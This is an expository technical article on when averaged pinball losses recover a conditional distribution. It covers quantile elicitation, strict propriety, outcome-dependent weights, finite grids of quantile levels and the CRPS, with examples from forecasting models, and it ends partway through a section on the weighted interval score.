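# When averaged pinball losses recover a conditional distribution, and when they do not

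## Forecasting a distribution through its quantiles

A point forecast gives one number for an unknown quantity. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, which describes how likely the quantity is to fall in any range of values. A distribution can be conveniently written as a list of quantiles, the values that the quantity stays at or below with probability 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression, the standard method for learning quantiles from data, in 1978. Many large forecasting models are now trained with its loss function, the pinball loss. The usual procedure averages this loss over a set of probability levels and treats the predicted quantiles as a forecast of the whole distribution. Whether that is justified depends on the levels and, less obviously, on the numbers fed into the loss during training.

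### The distribution, and what it is conditional on

Write $Y$ for the outcome, the quantity to be forecast as people eventually observe it, and $x$ for the information the forecaster has beforehand. The conditional distribution of $Y$ given $x$ has the distribution function

$$F(y \mid x) = P(Y \le y \mid x).$$

For a flat on a rental site, $F(120 \mid x) = 0.7$ means that someone who knows only $x$ should put a 70 per cent chance on its price being 120 dollars or less.

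The quantile function reads the same curve in the other direction. For a quantile level $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

$$Q(\tau \mid x) = \min\{\,y : F(y \mid x) \ge \tau\,\},$$

the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least $\tau$. Level 0.5 gives the median, and the levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 give the nine deciles. The word "smallest" matters when the distribution has jumps. If the price is 100 with probability 0.6 and 150 with probability 0.4, the quantile is 100 at every level up to 0.6 and 150 at every level above it. Anyone who knows $Q$ at all levels can reconstruct $F$, and the other way round, which is why quantiles are a possible route to the distribution in the first place.

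The "given $x$" is easy to drop in conversation, but dropping it causes trouble, as a small example from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), *Combining Predictive Distributions*, shows. Let $\mu$ be drawn from $N(0, 1)$, and let $Y$ then be drawn from $N(\mu, 1)$, where the second parameter is the variance. A forecaster who sees $\mu$ should issue $N(\mu, 1)$. A forecaster who sees nothing should issue $N(0, 2)$, because the variance of $\mu$ adds to the variance of the noise around it. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given that information, so each of these forecasts is ideal relative to what its forecaster sees.

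The two forecasts can still be far apart. If $\mu$ is 1.5, the informed forecaster's 0.9-quantile is 2.78, while the uninformed forecaster's is 1.81, as it always is. Both are correct given what each forecaster knows. The distribution that training can recover therefore depends on the choice of $x$, and a model that reads only $x$ can at best recover the distribution of $Y$ given $x$.

### The pinball loss

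Let $q$ be a forecast of the $\tau$-quantile and $y$ the value that it meets. The pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

The pinball loss at level $\tau$ is $\tau$ times the shortfall when the forecast is too low and $1-\tau$ times the excess when it is too high. At level 0.9, a forecast of 80 has a loss of $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ if the outcome is 100 and $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ if the outcome is 60, although it misses by 20 in both cases. At level 0.1 the two losses are reversed. At level 0.5, which corresponds to the median, both are 10, because the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

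This asymmetry pulls a level-0.9 forecast up to a point that the outcome rarely exceeds. For any distribution of $y$, the expected loss is smallest exactly at the $\tau$-quantile, so the loss is said to *elicit* that quantile.

The expected loss also depends on how much the forecaster knows. At the correct $\tau$-quantile of a normal distribution, the expected pinball loss is the standard deviation times the standard normal density at the standard normal $\tau$-quantile. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, at level 0.9, this is about 0.175 for the forecaster who sees $\mu$ and 0.248 for the one who does not. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved a more general result. If two forecasters each issue the correct quantile given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one has the lower expected loss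 unless their forecasts coincide.

Such ties do happen, as in one of Holzmann and Eulert's examples, given here with numbers filled in. A fair coin determines the distribution of $Y$, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on heads, and normal with mean −1.28 and standard deviation 2 on tails. The 0.9-quantile is 1.28 either way, so a forecaster who sees the coin and one who does not will report the same number at level 0.9 and have the same average loss. The distributions behind their reports are nevertheless different (the 0.1-quantile is −1.28 on heads and −3.84 on tails). Because a forecast can be exactly right at a single level and still reveal very little about the distribution, forecasters predict many levels at once.

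### The usual recipe

Choose a grid of levels $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$. Give the model one output per level, so that for each input $x_i$ it returns $K$ numbers $\hat q_1(x_i), \dots, \hat q_K(x_i)$. Then adjust its parameters to make the average loss over the grid and over the $N$ training cases as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_{\tau_k}\big(y_i, \hat q_k(x_i)\big).$$

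The loss compares the forecasts with the number $y_i$, called the *label*. If the grid is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, the forecasts for one case are 70, 95 and 130, and the label is 100, then the three losses are 3, 2.5 and 3, and the case contributes their mean, about 2.83. Each forecast is compared with the same label, using a weighting that depends on its level, and no term in the sum compares one forecast with another.

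This is current practice in time-series forecasting, particularly in foundation models, which learn from many series and then forecast new ones without retraining. Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, has nine outputs per future time step, one for each decile, and is trained on the pinball loss averaged over the nine levels (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, *Toto 2.0*, 2026). The earlier version of Toto fitted a mixture of Student-t distributions, which became numerically unstable as the team scaled the model up. The paper describes quantile outputs as now standard among the leading models. The slope of the pinball loss is either $-\tau$ or $1-\tau$, so the gradient does not depend on the size of the error, and the team changed the optimiser partly for that reason.

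The grids of quantile levels vary. *Timestral* (2026), the report on Mistral AI's forecasting models, uses 21 equally weighted levels from 0.01 to 0.99. *MACROCAST* (2026), a model for macroeconomic series, uses the nine deciles, and *FlexCast* (2026) uses up to 99 levels. The loss does not force the predicted quantiles to be in order, so a predicted 0.8-quantile can be above the predicted 0.9-quantile. The models handle these crossings differently. Khwaja and colleagues sort the outputs when the model makes a forecast. Timestral's outputs cannot cross, because the model predicts the median and builds the other levels by adding or subtracting positive steps. *MACROCAST* leaves any crossings as they are.

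The recipe is not universal. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, went through the stated training objectives of eighteen such models. Six used a quantile loss. Another six used squared error, which aims at the mean, and the remaining six fitted a predictive distribution directly, by likelihood or something related. (The first Toto is in that last group.)

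In all the quantile-trained models above, each forecast has one label $y_i$, which is the value the series actually took at that time step.

### One listing, several prices

That changes when a single case comes with several outcomes. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, fine-tuned language models to predict an Airbnb listing's price distribution from text giving its title, description, amenities, location and property type. They took each listing's monthly prices between September 2024 and August 2025 from Inside Airbnb, a public collection of listing snapshots, and kept the listings with at least four prices, about 840,000 in 55 cities. The models predict the quantiles at 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99.

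Here $x$ is the listing's text rather than the flat itself, so $F(y \mid x)$ covers the prices of any flat that the same words could describe. Zhu and colleagues treat the several prices of a listing as independent draws from this distribution. This assumption is convenient, but it is a strong one for twelve months of prices set by one host.

An invented listing has five observed prices: 90, 100, 110, 130 and 180 dollars. The median is 110. For the other levels, Zhu and colleagues compute *empirical quantiles*, which are quantiles of the observed prices, by interpolation. With $M$ sorted prices, level $\tau$ has fractional rank $1 + (M-1)\tau$. Level 0.9 therefore has rank 4.6 among the five prices, six tenths of the way from the fourth price to the fifth, which gives 160. Level 0.1 gives 94 by the same rule. The definition of a quantile above, applied strictly to the five prices, would give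 180 at level 0.9, a visible difference because there are so few prices. Interpolation is also practical because it gives every listing 99 labels, whether it has four prices or twelve.

So what should go into the loss? There are at least four candidates.

- **Pooled pinball loss.** Compute the pinball loss on every raw price, at every level, and average over the prices; this is ordinary quantile regression with several outcomes per case.
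- **Pinball loss on the median.** Reduce the prices to their median and use that one number as the label at all levels.
- **Pinball loss on empirical quantiles.** At each level, use the empirical quantile for that same level as the label, and keep the pinball loss.
- **Quantile matching.** Use the same empirical quantiles as labels, but replace the pinball loss by the absolute or squared difference between prediction and label.

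Zhu and colleagues call the second and third recipes Pinball-Med and Pinball-Q. They call the fourth Wasserstein matching, after a distance between distributions that, in one dimension, is the average gap between their quantile functions over all levels. They include Pinball-Med, even though five prices are available, because earlier work on language models often had just one number per text and trained every quantile output against it.

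For the invented listing, suppose that the model's current prediction at level 0.9 is 150 dollars:

| Recipe | Labels at levels 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Loss at level 0.9 for a prediction of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled pinball loss | all five prices at each level | 8.8 |
| Pinball loss on the median | 110, 110, 110 | 4 |
| Pinball loss on empirical quantiles | 94, 110, 160 | 9 |
| Quantile matching | 94, 110, 160 | 10 (absolute) or 100 (squared) |

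The third and fourth recipes give similar values here, 9 and 10, only because the prediction is too low. If the prediction were 170, the pinball loss on the empirical quantile would drop to 1, while the absolute difference would still be 10. The second recipe has a low loss at 150 only because its label is 110 and the pinball loss at level 0.9 penalizes overshooting lightly. The second recipe's loss does not depend on the raw price of 180, which contributes most of the pooled loss.

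All four recipes give a model with 99 outputs per listing, each paired with a level, and in all four the training loss will go down. The outputs can always be plotted as a price distribution, but they are the quantiles of $F(y \mid x)$ only if those quantiles minimize the loss. The four losses differ in their labels, their penalties or both, so for each one we need to work out what the output at level 0.9 approaches as the number of training listings grows, and whether the outcome is still at or below that price nine times in ten.

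## Why the pinball loss elicits a quantile

The simplest setting has one quantile level and one outcome per case, and that outcome is the label. We fix the input $x$ and write $F(y)$ for $F(y \mid x)$.

Suppose the current forecast is $q$ and someone raises it by a tiny amount $h$. If the outcome lies above $q$, the shortfall shrinks by $h$ and the loss falls by $\tau h$. If the outcome lies at or below $q$, the excess grows by $h$ and the loss rises by $(1-\tau)h$. The first case has probability $1 - F(q)$ and the second has probability $F(q)$, so the expected loss changes by

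$$h\,\big[(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau(1 - F(q))\big] = h\,\big[F(q) - \tau\big].$$

The slope of the expected loss is therefore $F(q) - \tau$. Raising the forecast $q$ lowers the expected loss while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is above $\tau$. Since $F$ never decreases, the expected loss falls and then rises, and its minimum is where $F$ reaches $\tau$, which is the $\tau$-quantile.

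The gradient doesn't depend on the size of the error, so prices of 180 dollars and 18,000 dollars pull a forecast of 150 dollars upwards equally hard. A loss whose pull grew with the distance would elicit something other than a quantile, as squared error elicits the mean.

Take an outcome that is uniform between 0 and 100, at level 0.9. Here $F(q) = q/100$, the slope is $q/100 - 0.9$, and the minimum is at 90. The expected loss at a forecast $q$ is

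$$0.9\,\frac{(100-q)^2}{200} + 0.1\,\frac{q^2}{200},$$

which is 0.45 + 4.05 = 4.5 at the true quantile and 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0 at 80. It is also 5.0 at 100. Even at the best possible forecast, most of the loss comes from outcomes below it, which is where nine outcomes in ten should be. A positive loss is therefore no sign of a bad forecast, and only differences between forecasts mean anything.

Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, uses the same first-order condition to design payments for experts, but notes that a risk-averse expert's best report need not be the true quantile. Such an expert maximises the expected utility of the payment instead of the expected payment. Similarly, applying a nonlinear function to each case's loss before averaging can change the training target. For example, squaring the pinball loss at level 0.5 gives a quarter of the squared error,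 so the minimiser becomes the mean.

Training minimises the average loss over many inputs. A model that can represent any function of $x$ does this by minimising the expected loss at each $x$ separately. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, state that where the quantile is unique, the conditional quantile function is the only minimiser, apart from changes on inputs of probability zero. This result does not cover a linear model fitted to a curved quantile function.

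### What a near-minimal loss guarantees

In practice no model reaches the minimum, so it matters how far from the quantile a nearly minimal forecast can be. Adding up the slope from the true quantile $q^*$ to the forecast $q$ gives the excess loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\rho_\tau(Y, q) - \mathbb{E}\,\rho_\tau(Y, q^*) = \int_{q^*}^{q} \big(F(t) - \tau\big)\,dt.$$

For the uniform outcome, the excess expected loss is $(q-90)^2/200$, so forecasting 80 instead of 90 adds 0.5. More generally, if the outcome has density $f$ near the quantile $q^*$, the excess is about $\tfrac12 f(q^*)(q-q^*)^2$. It is small when the forecast is close to the quantile, but also when the density there is low.

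Consider prices that are uniform between 0 and 100 dollars with probability 0.85 and uniform between 100 and 1,000 dollars with probability 0.15. The 0.9-quantile is 400 dollars, and the expected pinball loss there is 57.5. A forecast of 300 dollars raises the loss by only 0.83, or about 1.4 per cent, so a model could be 100 dollars off and the error would barely show in a training curve. The error in coverage is smaller, since the price is at or below 300 dollars with probability 0.883 instead of 0.9. Low density near the quantile makes it hard to locate in dollars, but also means that an error in dollars changes coverage less. Whether the dollar error or the coverage error matters depends on how the forecast is used.

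Steinwart and Christmann turned this into a general inequality for outcomes in a bounded range. If the density near the quantile stays above a positive constant, the forecast's error is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss. If the density instead falls to zero at the quantile in proportion to the distance from it, the square root becomes a cube root. Halving the guaranteed error then requires cutting the excess loss to an eighth instead of a quarter. For a model with many inputs, the constant also depends on an average over $x$ of how sparse each conditional distribution is around its quantile, so a minority of very sparse distributions can weaken the guarantee for the whole model.

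### Flat stretches, jumps and infinite means

The derivation relied on the unstated assumption that $F$ passes through $\tau$ at a single point, which can fail. For the earlier price, which is 100 with probability 0.6 and 150 with probability 0.4, the slope $F(q) - \tau$ at level 0.6 is zero between 100 and 150, so every forecast from 100 to 150 has an expected loss of 12. Steinwart and Christmann proved that the minimisers of the expected pinball loss are exactly the points of this closed interval, which many authors take as the definition of the quantile. Reporting its smallest point, here 100, is a convention that does not follow from the loss. A trained model may output 100, 150 or 125, depending on its architecture, its regularisation and what it has learned from similar inputs. The ambiguity occurs only at level 0.6. At 0.59 the only minimiser is 100, and at 0.61 it is 150.

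The same distribution has a jump at its median, 100. At level 0.5, the slope of the expected loss is −0.5 just below 100 and +0.1 just above it, so the minimum is still at 100, but the loss has a kink there instead of a smooth bottom. A jump at the quantile makes it easier to find, because the excess loss grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square. It also makes a common check unreliable, which is whether outcomes fall at or below the forecast median 50 per cent of the time. Here the price is at or below its median 60 per cent of the time, and no forecast could bring that to 50.

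Such cases are common in demand series with many zeros. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) scores forecasts of these series only at levels 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, because the lower quantiles are generally zero. If demand is zero with probability 0.7, the right forecast at level 0.1 is zero, and the outcome will be at or below it 70 per cent of the time.

An infinite mean is a different kind of trouble, because it makes the expected loss itself infinite. Let $P(Y > y) = 1/y$ for $y \ge 1$. The 0.9-quantile is 10, an unremarkable number, but the mean is infinite, and so is the expected pinball loss at every forecast. Formally all forecasts tie. The repair is to subtract a term that depends on $y$ alone, such as the loss of a fixed reference forecast. With the reference at 1, the expected difference in loss for a forecast $q \ge 1$ is

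$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{0.9}(Y, q) - \rho_{0.9}(Y, 1)\big] = 0.1\,(q-1) - \ln q .$$

This is −1.21 at 5, −1.40 at 10 and −1.10 at 20, with the minimum at 10, as it should be. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich, 2021) uses two such variants of the pinball loss, one of which is the usual loss minus $\tau y$. For outcomes above the forecast, this variant equals $-\tau q$ however large the outcome, so a heavy upper tail cannot make the expected loss infinite.

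Adding or subtracting a term that does not depend on $q$ leaves the gradient unchanged, so the training code stays the same. When outcomes have very heavy tails, a model's average test loss may never settle, because each new extreme outcome shifts it. Two models can still be compared by averaging the difference between their losses on each outcome, because that difference is never larger than the gap between their forecasts times the larger of $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

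### Every loss that elicits a quantile

The pinball loss is one member of a family. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general form, which he credits to earlier work by Thomson and by Saerens:

$$S(q, y) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \tau\big)\,\big(g(q) - g(y)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is a function that never decreases. These are the generalised piecewise linear losses, and $g(y) = y$ gives back the pinball loss. The theorem runs in both directions. Take a loss that is zero for a perfect forecast and never negative, continuous in $q$, and smooth in $q$ except where $q = y$. Then it elicits the $\tau$-quantile for all distributions on bounded intervals if and only if it has this form. If $g$ is strictly increasing and $g(Y)$ has a finite mean, nothing except the quantile (or a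 point of the quantile interval) minimises the expected loss. In 2012 Mark Schervish, Jay Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld gave necessary and sufficient conditions for distributions without such restrictions. Gneiting's term for a loss that elicits a property is "consistent" for it, which is a different matter from a forecast converging to the truth as data accumulate.

The form comes from an argument that Gneiting traces to unpublished work by Kent Osband from 1985. The function $\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \tau$ has expectation $F(q) - \tau$, which is zero at the quantile. Any smooth loss that elicits the quantile must also have zero expected slope there for every distribution, including those with only two possible outcomes. Comparing such two-point distributions shows that the slope of the loss must be $\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \tau$ times a factor that may depend on $q$ but not on $y$. Integrating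 over $q$ gives the formula above, with $g'(q)$ as the factor. The expected loss then has slope $g'(q)\,(F(q) - \tau)$, which has the same root.

For positive outcomes, choosing $g(y) = \log y$ means computing the pinball loss on log prices. The target, after exponentiating, is still the quantile of the price, a property that does not generally hold for the mean. This choice also makes the expected loss finite in the heavy-tailed example, because $\log Y$ has mean 1 there.

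Taking logs of the forecast and the outcome changes the penalty for a miss. For the uniform outcome at level 0.9, the pinball loss is the same at 80 and at 100, whereas in logs the excess over the minimum is about 0.0060 at 80 and 0.0052 at 100, so 100 scores better. Proper scoring rules all rank the truth first, but as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, they can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

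*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every loss in the family is a weighted mixture of elementary losses, each tied to one threshold $\theta$. An elementary loss is $\tau$ if only the outcome exceeds $\theta$, $1-\tau$ if only the forecast does, and zero otherwise. A forecast above $\theta$ has a lower expected loss than one at or below it exactly when $F(\theta) < \tau$, so the $\tau$-quantile minimizes the expected elementary loss at every threshold. The pinball loss gives all thresholds equal weight.

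### Proper, but not strictly proper

Papers often describe the quantile loss as a proper scoring rule, as *Intermittent time series forecasting* does. This is correct, but readers can easily mistake it for a stronger claim.

The result so far concerns a single number, the $\tau$-quantile, whereas a scoring rule grades a whole forecast distribution $G$ against an outcome $y$. One can make a scoring rule out of the pinball loss by reading the $\tau$-quantile off $G$, ignoring the rest, and computing

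$$R(G, y) = \rho_\tau\big(y, Q_G(\tau)\big).$$

Gneiting showed that this construction always gives a proper rule. If $F$ is the true distribution, then reporting $F$ means reporting its $\tau$-quantile. No other number has a lower expected loss, so no other reported distribution does either.

But a forecast other than the true distribution can have the same expected loss. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 100, and the forecast is uniform between 40 and 60. The forecast and the true distribution both have median 50, so at level 0.5 both have the loss $|y - 50|/2$ for every outcome $y$, and an expected loss of 12.5. No amount of data will separate them on this score, even though the forecast gives zero probability to outcomes below 40 or above 60, which occur 80 per cent of the time. The pinball loss at level 0.5 is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

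The missing word matters because strictness is what recovering a distribution requires. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of inputs and outcomes it covers, the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $x$ is the only minimiser of the expected score. (CRPS, which combines the pinball losses at all levels, meets this condition for distributions with a finite mean.)

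### Weights that depend on the outcome

Adding a function of $y$ to the loss changes nothing about the minimiser, and neither does multiplying the loss by a positive constant. It would be natural to guess that multiplying by a positive function of $y$ is also harmless, and it is not. With a weight $w(y)$, the slope of the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(Y)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \le q\} - \tau)\big],$$

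which is zero when the outcomes at or below $q$ carry a share $\tau$ of the total *weight*, rather than a share $\tau$ of the probability. The minimiser is the $\tau$-quantile of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to $w(y) f(y)$. Gneiting proved this for weighted losses in general, with whatever property the unweighted loss elicits in place of the quantile.

The best-known case is the weight $1/y$, which turns absolute error into absolute percentage error. Suppose the outcome is lognormal and its logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Multiplying its density by $1/y$ and renormalizing gives another lognormal. The mean of the logarithm falls by the variance, 0.25, so every quantile is multiplied by $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$.

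| Level | True quantile | Minimiser with weight $1/y$ | Actual chance that the outcome is at or below the minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.48 | 78% |

A forecaster who minimises this weighted loss perfectly will be badly calibrated at every level. The effect can be much worse, as in a simulation by Gneiting in which three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The first knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true conditional mean, and had an average absolute percentage error of about 258,000. The second always forecast 0.05 and scored about 14,000. The third always forecast $10^{-10}$ and had the lowest score, 1.00. The asset value is often so close to zero that the weighted density has an infinite integral, and the smaller the positive forecast, the lower the expected score.

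Selecting cases by their outcomes is also a form of weighting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) analyses judging forecasts only on extreme events, which gives weight 1 to outcomes above some threshold and weight 0 to the rest. For the uniform outcome, scoring level 0.9 only when the outcome reaches 80 moves the best forecast from 90 to 98, the 0.9-quantile of the scored outcomes.

Weights that depend only on the input $x$ don't change the target quantile, because they are constants for a fixed $x$. They only change how much each case counts in the average. For example, *Intermittent time series forecasting* divides each series' loss by the loss of that series' own historical quantile on the training data, a divisor that is fixed before the test outcomes arrive. Taking logarithms is the other way to measure relative error without changing the target. The slope of the expected loss is then $(F(q)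 - \tau)/q$, which is still zero where $F(q) = \tau$.

### Scores divided by the sum of the outcomes

Forecasting benchmarks cover series of very different sizes, and a common remedy is to divide the total pinball loss by the total of the outcomes. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Zeus*, a paper on a time-series foundation model, give the version in the GIFT-Eval benchmark, a collection of 23 datasets and 144,000 series. At each level it is

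$$\mathrm{wQL}[\tau] = 2\,\frac{\sum_t \rho_\tau(y_t, \hat q_t)}{\sum_t |y_t|},$$

and the benchmark's "CRPS" is the average of this over a grid of levels. Zeus itself trains on the ordinary pinball loss, without the denominator. So the training target is the true quantile, and the question is whether the score rewards something slightly different.

Strictly speaking, dividing by a sum of the outcomes does shift the target. Each loss carries a weight that falls as its own outcome rises, so the best forecast is a little too low. With a single outcome in the sum, the score at the median is again the absolute percentage error, and the lognormal target is 0.78 instead of 1. Each outcome affects the denominator less as the sum gets longer. For $n$ independent outcomes from that lognormal distribution, a first-order calculation gives a target of about $1 - 0.24/n$, which is 0.97 for eight outcomes,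 0.99 for 24 and 0.9998 for a thousand.

That calculation depends heavily on the outcomes being independent. Outcomes in a forecast window often rise and fall together, as when a whole week of demand turns out high. If a factor shared by the whole window accounts for half the variance of the log outcomes, and the forecaster does not know it in advance, the target approaches 0.88 rather than 1 as the window grows. If the factor accounts for all the variance, the target is 0.78 at every window length. Series that are mostly zeros have another problem, because a window with a tiny total gets an enormous weight.

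How a benchmark pools its cases therefore matters more than the formula. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) normalises over a single target's forecast window, so the weight can matter, particularly if windows are short or their outcomes move together. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) divides by one sum over all test samples and time steps. For its step-by-step results, it divides by a sum over all samples at that step. With many samples that do not move together, the distortion is negligible.

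On a single test set, all models face the same outcomes and hence the same denominator, so dividing by it cannot change their ranking. Gneiting makes the same point about scores that divide by the loss of a simple reference forecast, and expects the theory of elicitation to carry over to them at least when the test sample is large. GIFT-Eval also divides by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. If both scores cover the same outcomes, the sums of $|y_t|$ cancel, leaving the naive forecast's loss as the denominator. The ranking can change when such ratios are averaged over many short windows, because a model that forecasts low will then do well in the windows that get the most weight.

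## What a finite grid of levels determines

A single pinball loss leaves most of the distribution undetermined, so the usual method averages the loss over a grid of $K$ levels. For now, we assume that each case has one outcome, which is the label at every level. At a fixed $x$, let $F$ be the true conditional distribution, and suppose a forecaster has minimised the averaged loss exactly. How much of $F$ do the resulting $K$ numbers determine?

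### The average splits level by level

With positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the expected loss of the forecasts $q_1, \dots, q_K$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}\,\rho_{\tau_k}(Y, q_k).$$

Each $q_k$ appears in exactly one term. A forecaster who can choose the $K$ numbers freely can therefore minimise each term separately, and the minimiser of term $k$ is the true quantile $Q(\tau_k \mid x)$ whatever the value of $w_k$. Weighting the median a thousand times more heavily than the 0.9-quantile gives the same answer as equal weights. (Weights do matter once the outputs share parameters, because the model then trades errors at one level against errors at another.)

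This splitting extends beyond the pinball loss. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2016 result by Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel that, under mild regularity conditions, any loss that elicits quantiles at several levels is a sum of single-level losses, one per level. Replacing the pinball loss with another such loss on the same nine outputs would therefore still elicit only the same nine quantiles.

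### Distributions that tie

The averaged loss, like the loss at a single level, is a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule for whole forecast distributions. Distributions with the same $K$ quantiles all get the same score.

Distributions with the same nine deciles can have different means and upper tails. The standard normal distribution has a 0.9-quantile of 1.28. Let $G$ match it up to 1.28 and spread the remaining tenth of the probability evenly between 1.28 and 21.28. Let $H$ also match it up to 1.28 but put the remaining tenth at 1.28 itself, so that larger outcomes are impossible. All three have the same nine deciles, but the 99th percentile is 2.33 for the normal, 19.28 for $G$ and 1.28 for $H$. The mean is 0 for the normal and 0.95 for $G$.

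The deciles fix a continuous $F$ at nine points and mark off ten intervals, each with a tenth of the probability. At a value between the 0.6- and 0.7-quantiles, $F$ is between 0.6 and 0.7, so even a crude interpolation is off by at most 0.1. That error is tolerable in the middle of the distribution. In the upper tail, however, the total probability is only 0.1, so the chance of an outcome above 5 could be anything from zero to nearly 10 per cent.

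### All levels at once: the CRPS

The ties disappear when the average runs over every level between 0 and 1. The resulting score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), whose usual definition compares two distribution functions, the forecast $G$ and a step at the outcome $y$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(G, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(G(\theta) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le \theta\}\big)^2\, d\theta .$$

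To see why this is an integral of pinball losses, start from the pinball loss as an equally weighted mixture of elementary losses, one for each threshold $\theta$:

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \int \big[\tau\,\mathbf{1}\{q \le \theta < y\} + (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{y \le \theta < q\}\big]\, d\theta .$$

Now put in the forecast's own quantile, $q = Q_G(\tau)$, and integrate over $\tau$ at a fixed threshold. The quantile $Q_G(\tau)$ is at or below $\theta$ exactly when $\tau \le G(\theta)$. A threshold below the outcome therefore contributes

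$$\int_0^{G(\theta)} \tau\, d\tau = \tfrac12\, G(\theta)^2,$$

and a threshold at or above the outcome contributes

$$\int_{G(\theta)}^1 (1-\tau)\, d\tau = \tfrac12\,\big(1 - G(\theta)\big)^2 .$$

Doubling these and adding them up over all thresholds gives the CRPS, so

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(G, y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, Q_G(\tau)\big)\, d\tau .$$

*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces this identity to a 2007 paper by Laio and Tamea and gives a fuller proof, because the original integration by parts skipped some subtleties. The threshold argument does not require a density, so it also covers distributions with jumps.

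The first formula shows why the CRPS is strictly proper. At a fixed threshold, $\mathbf{1}\{Y \le \theta\}$ is 1 with probability $F(\theta)$ and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error of $G(\theta)$ is the variance of that indicator plus the squared bias, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(G, Y) = \int F(\theta)\big(1 - F(\theta)\big)\, d\theta + \int \big(G(\theta) - F(\theta)\big)^2\, d\theta .$$

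The first integral does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only if $G = F$. The first is finite exactly when $Y$ has a finite mean. Otherwise every forecast has infinite expected loss, as under the pinball loss. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), on financial portfolios, therefore states that the CRPS is proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite mean.

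Because the CRPS is strictly proper, every other forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution, but the difference can be tiny even when a forecast is badly wrong in the upper tail. For a standard normal outcome, the lowest possible expected CRPS is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 0.564. The forecast $G$, with its 99th percentile of 19.28, scores about 0.624, which is noticeably worse. The forecast $H$ rules out everything above 1.28, although one outcome in ten lands there, and scores only 0.0026 worse than the true distribution, a difference of less than half a per cent.

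### The same perfect forecast on different grids

In practice, the pinball loss is averaged over a finite grid of levels instead of integrated over all of them. For the perfect standard normal forecast, the expected pinball loss is 0.399 at the median, 0.175 at levels 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.027 at levels 0.01 and 0.99. Twice the average over the nine deciles is about 0.617, which is 9 per cent above the true CRPS because the grid leaves out the outermost levels, where the loss is small. Dividing the sum of the nine losses by ten instead of nine, which is equivalent to including the two ends with a loss of zero, lowers the figure to 0.556.

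Epidemiologists use another grid approximation, the weighted interval score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains it for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths as quantiles. The logarithmic score, a common choice for full distributions, requires a density, which a list of quantiles does not provide.

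The building block is a central prediction interval from $l$ to $u$, meant to miss the outcome with probability $\alpha$. Its interval score is the width plus a penalty for a miss:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l - y)_+ + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y - u)_+ ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. With predictive median $m$ and $K$ such intervals, the weighted interval score is

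$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac12}\Big(\tfrac12\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\Big).$$

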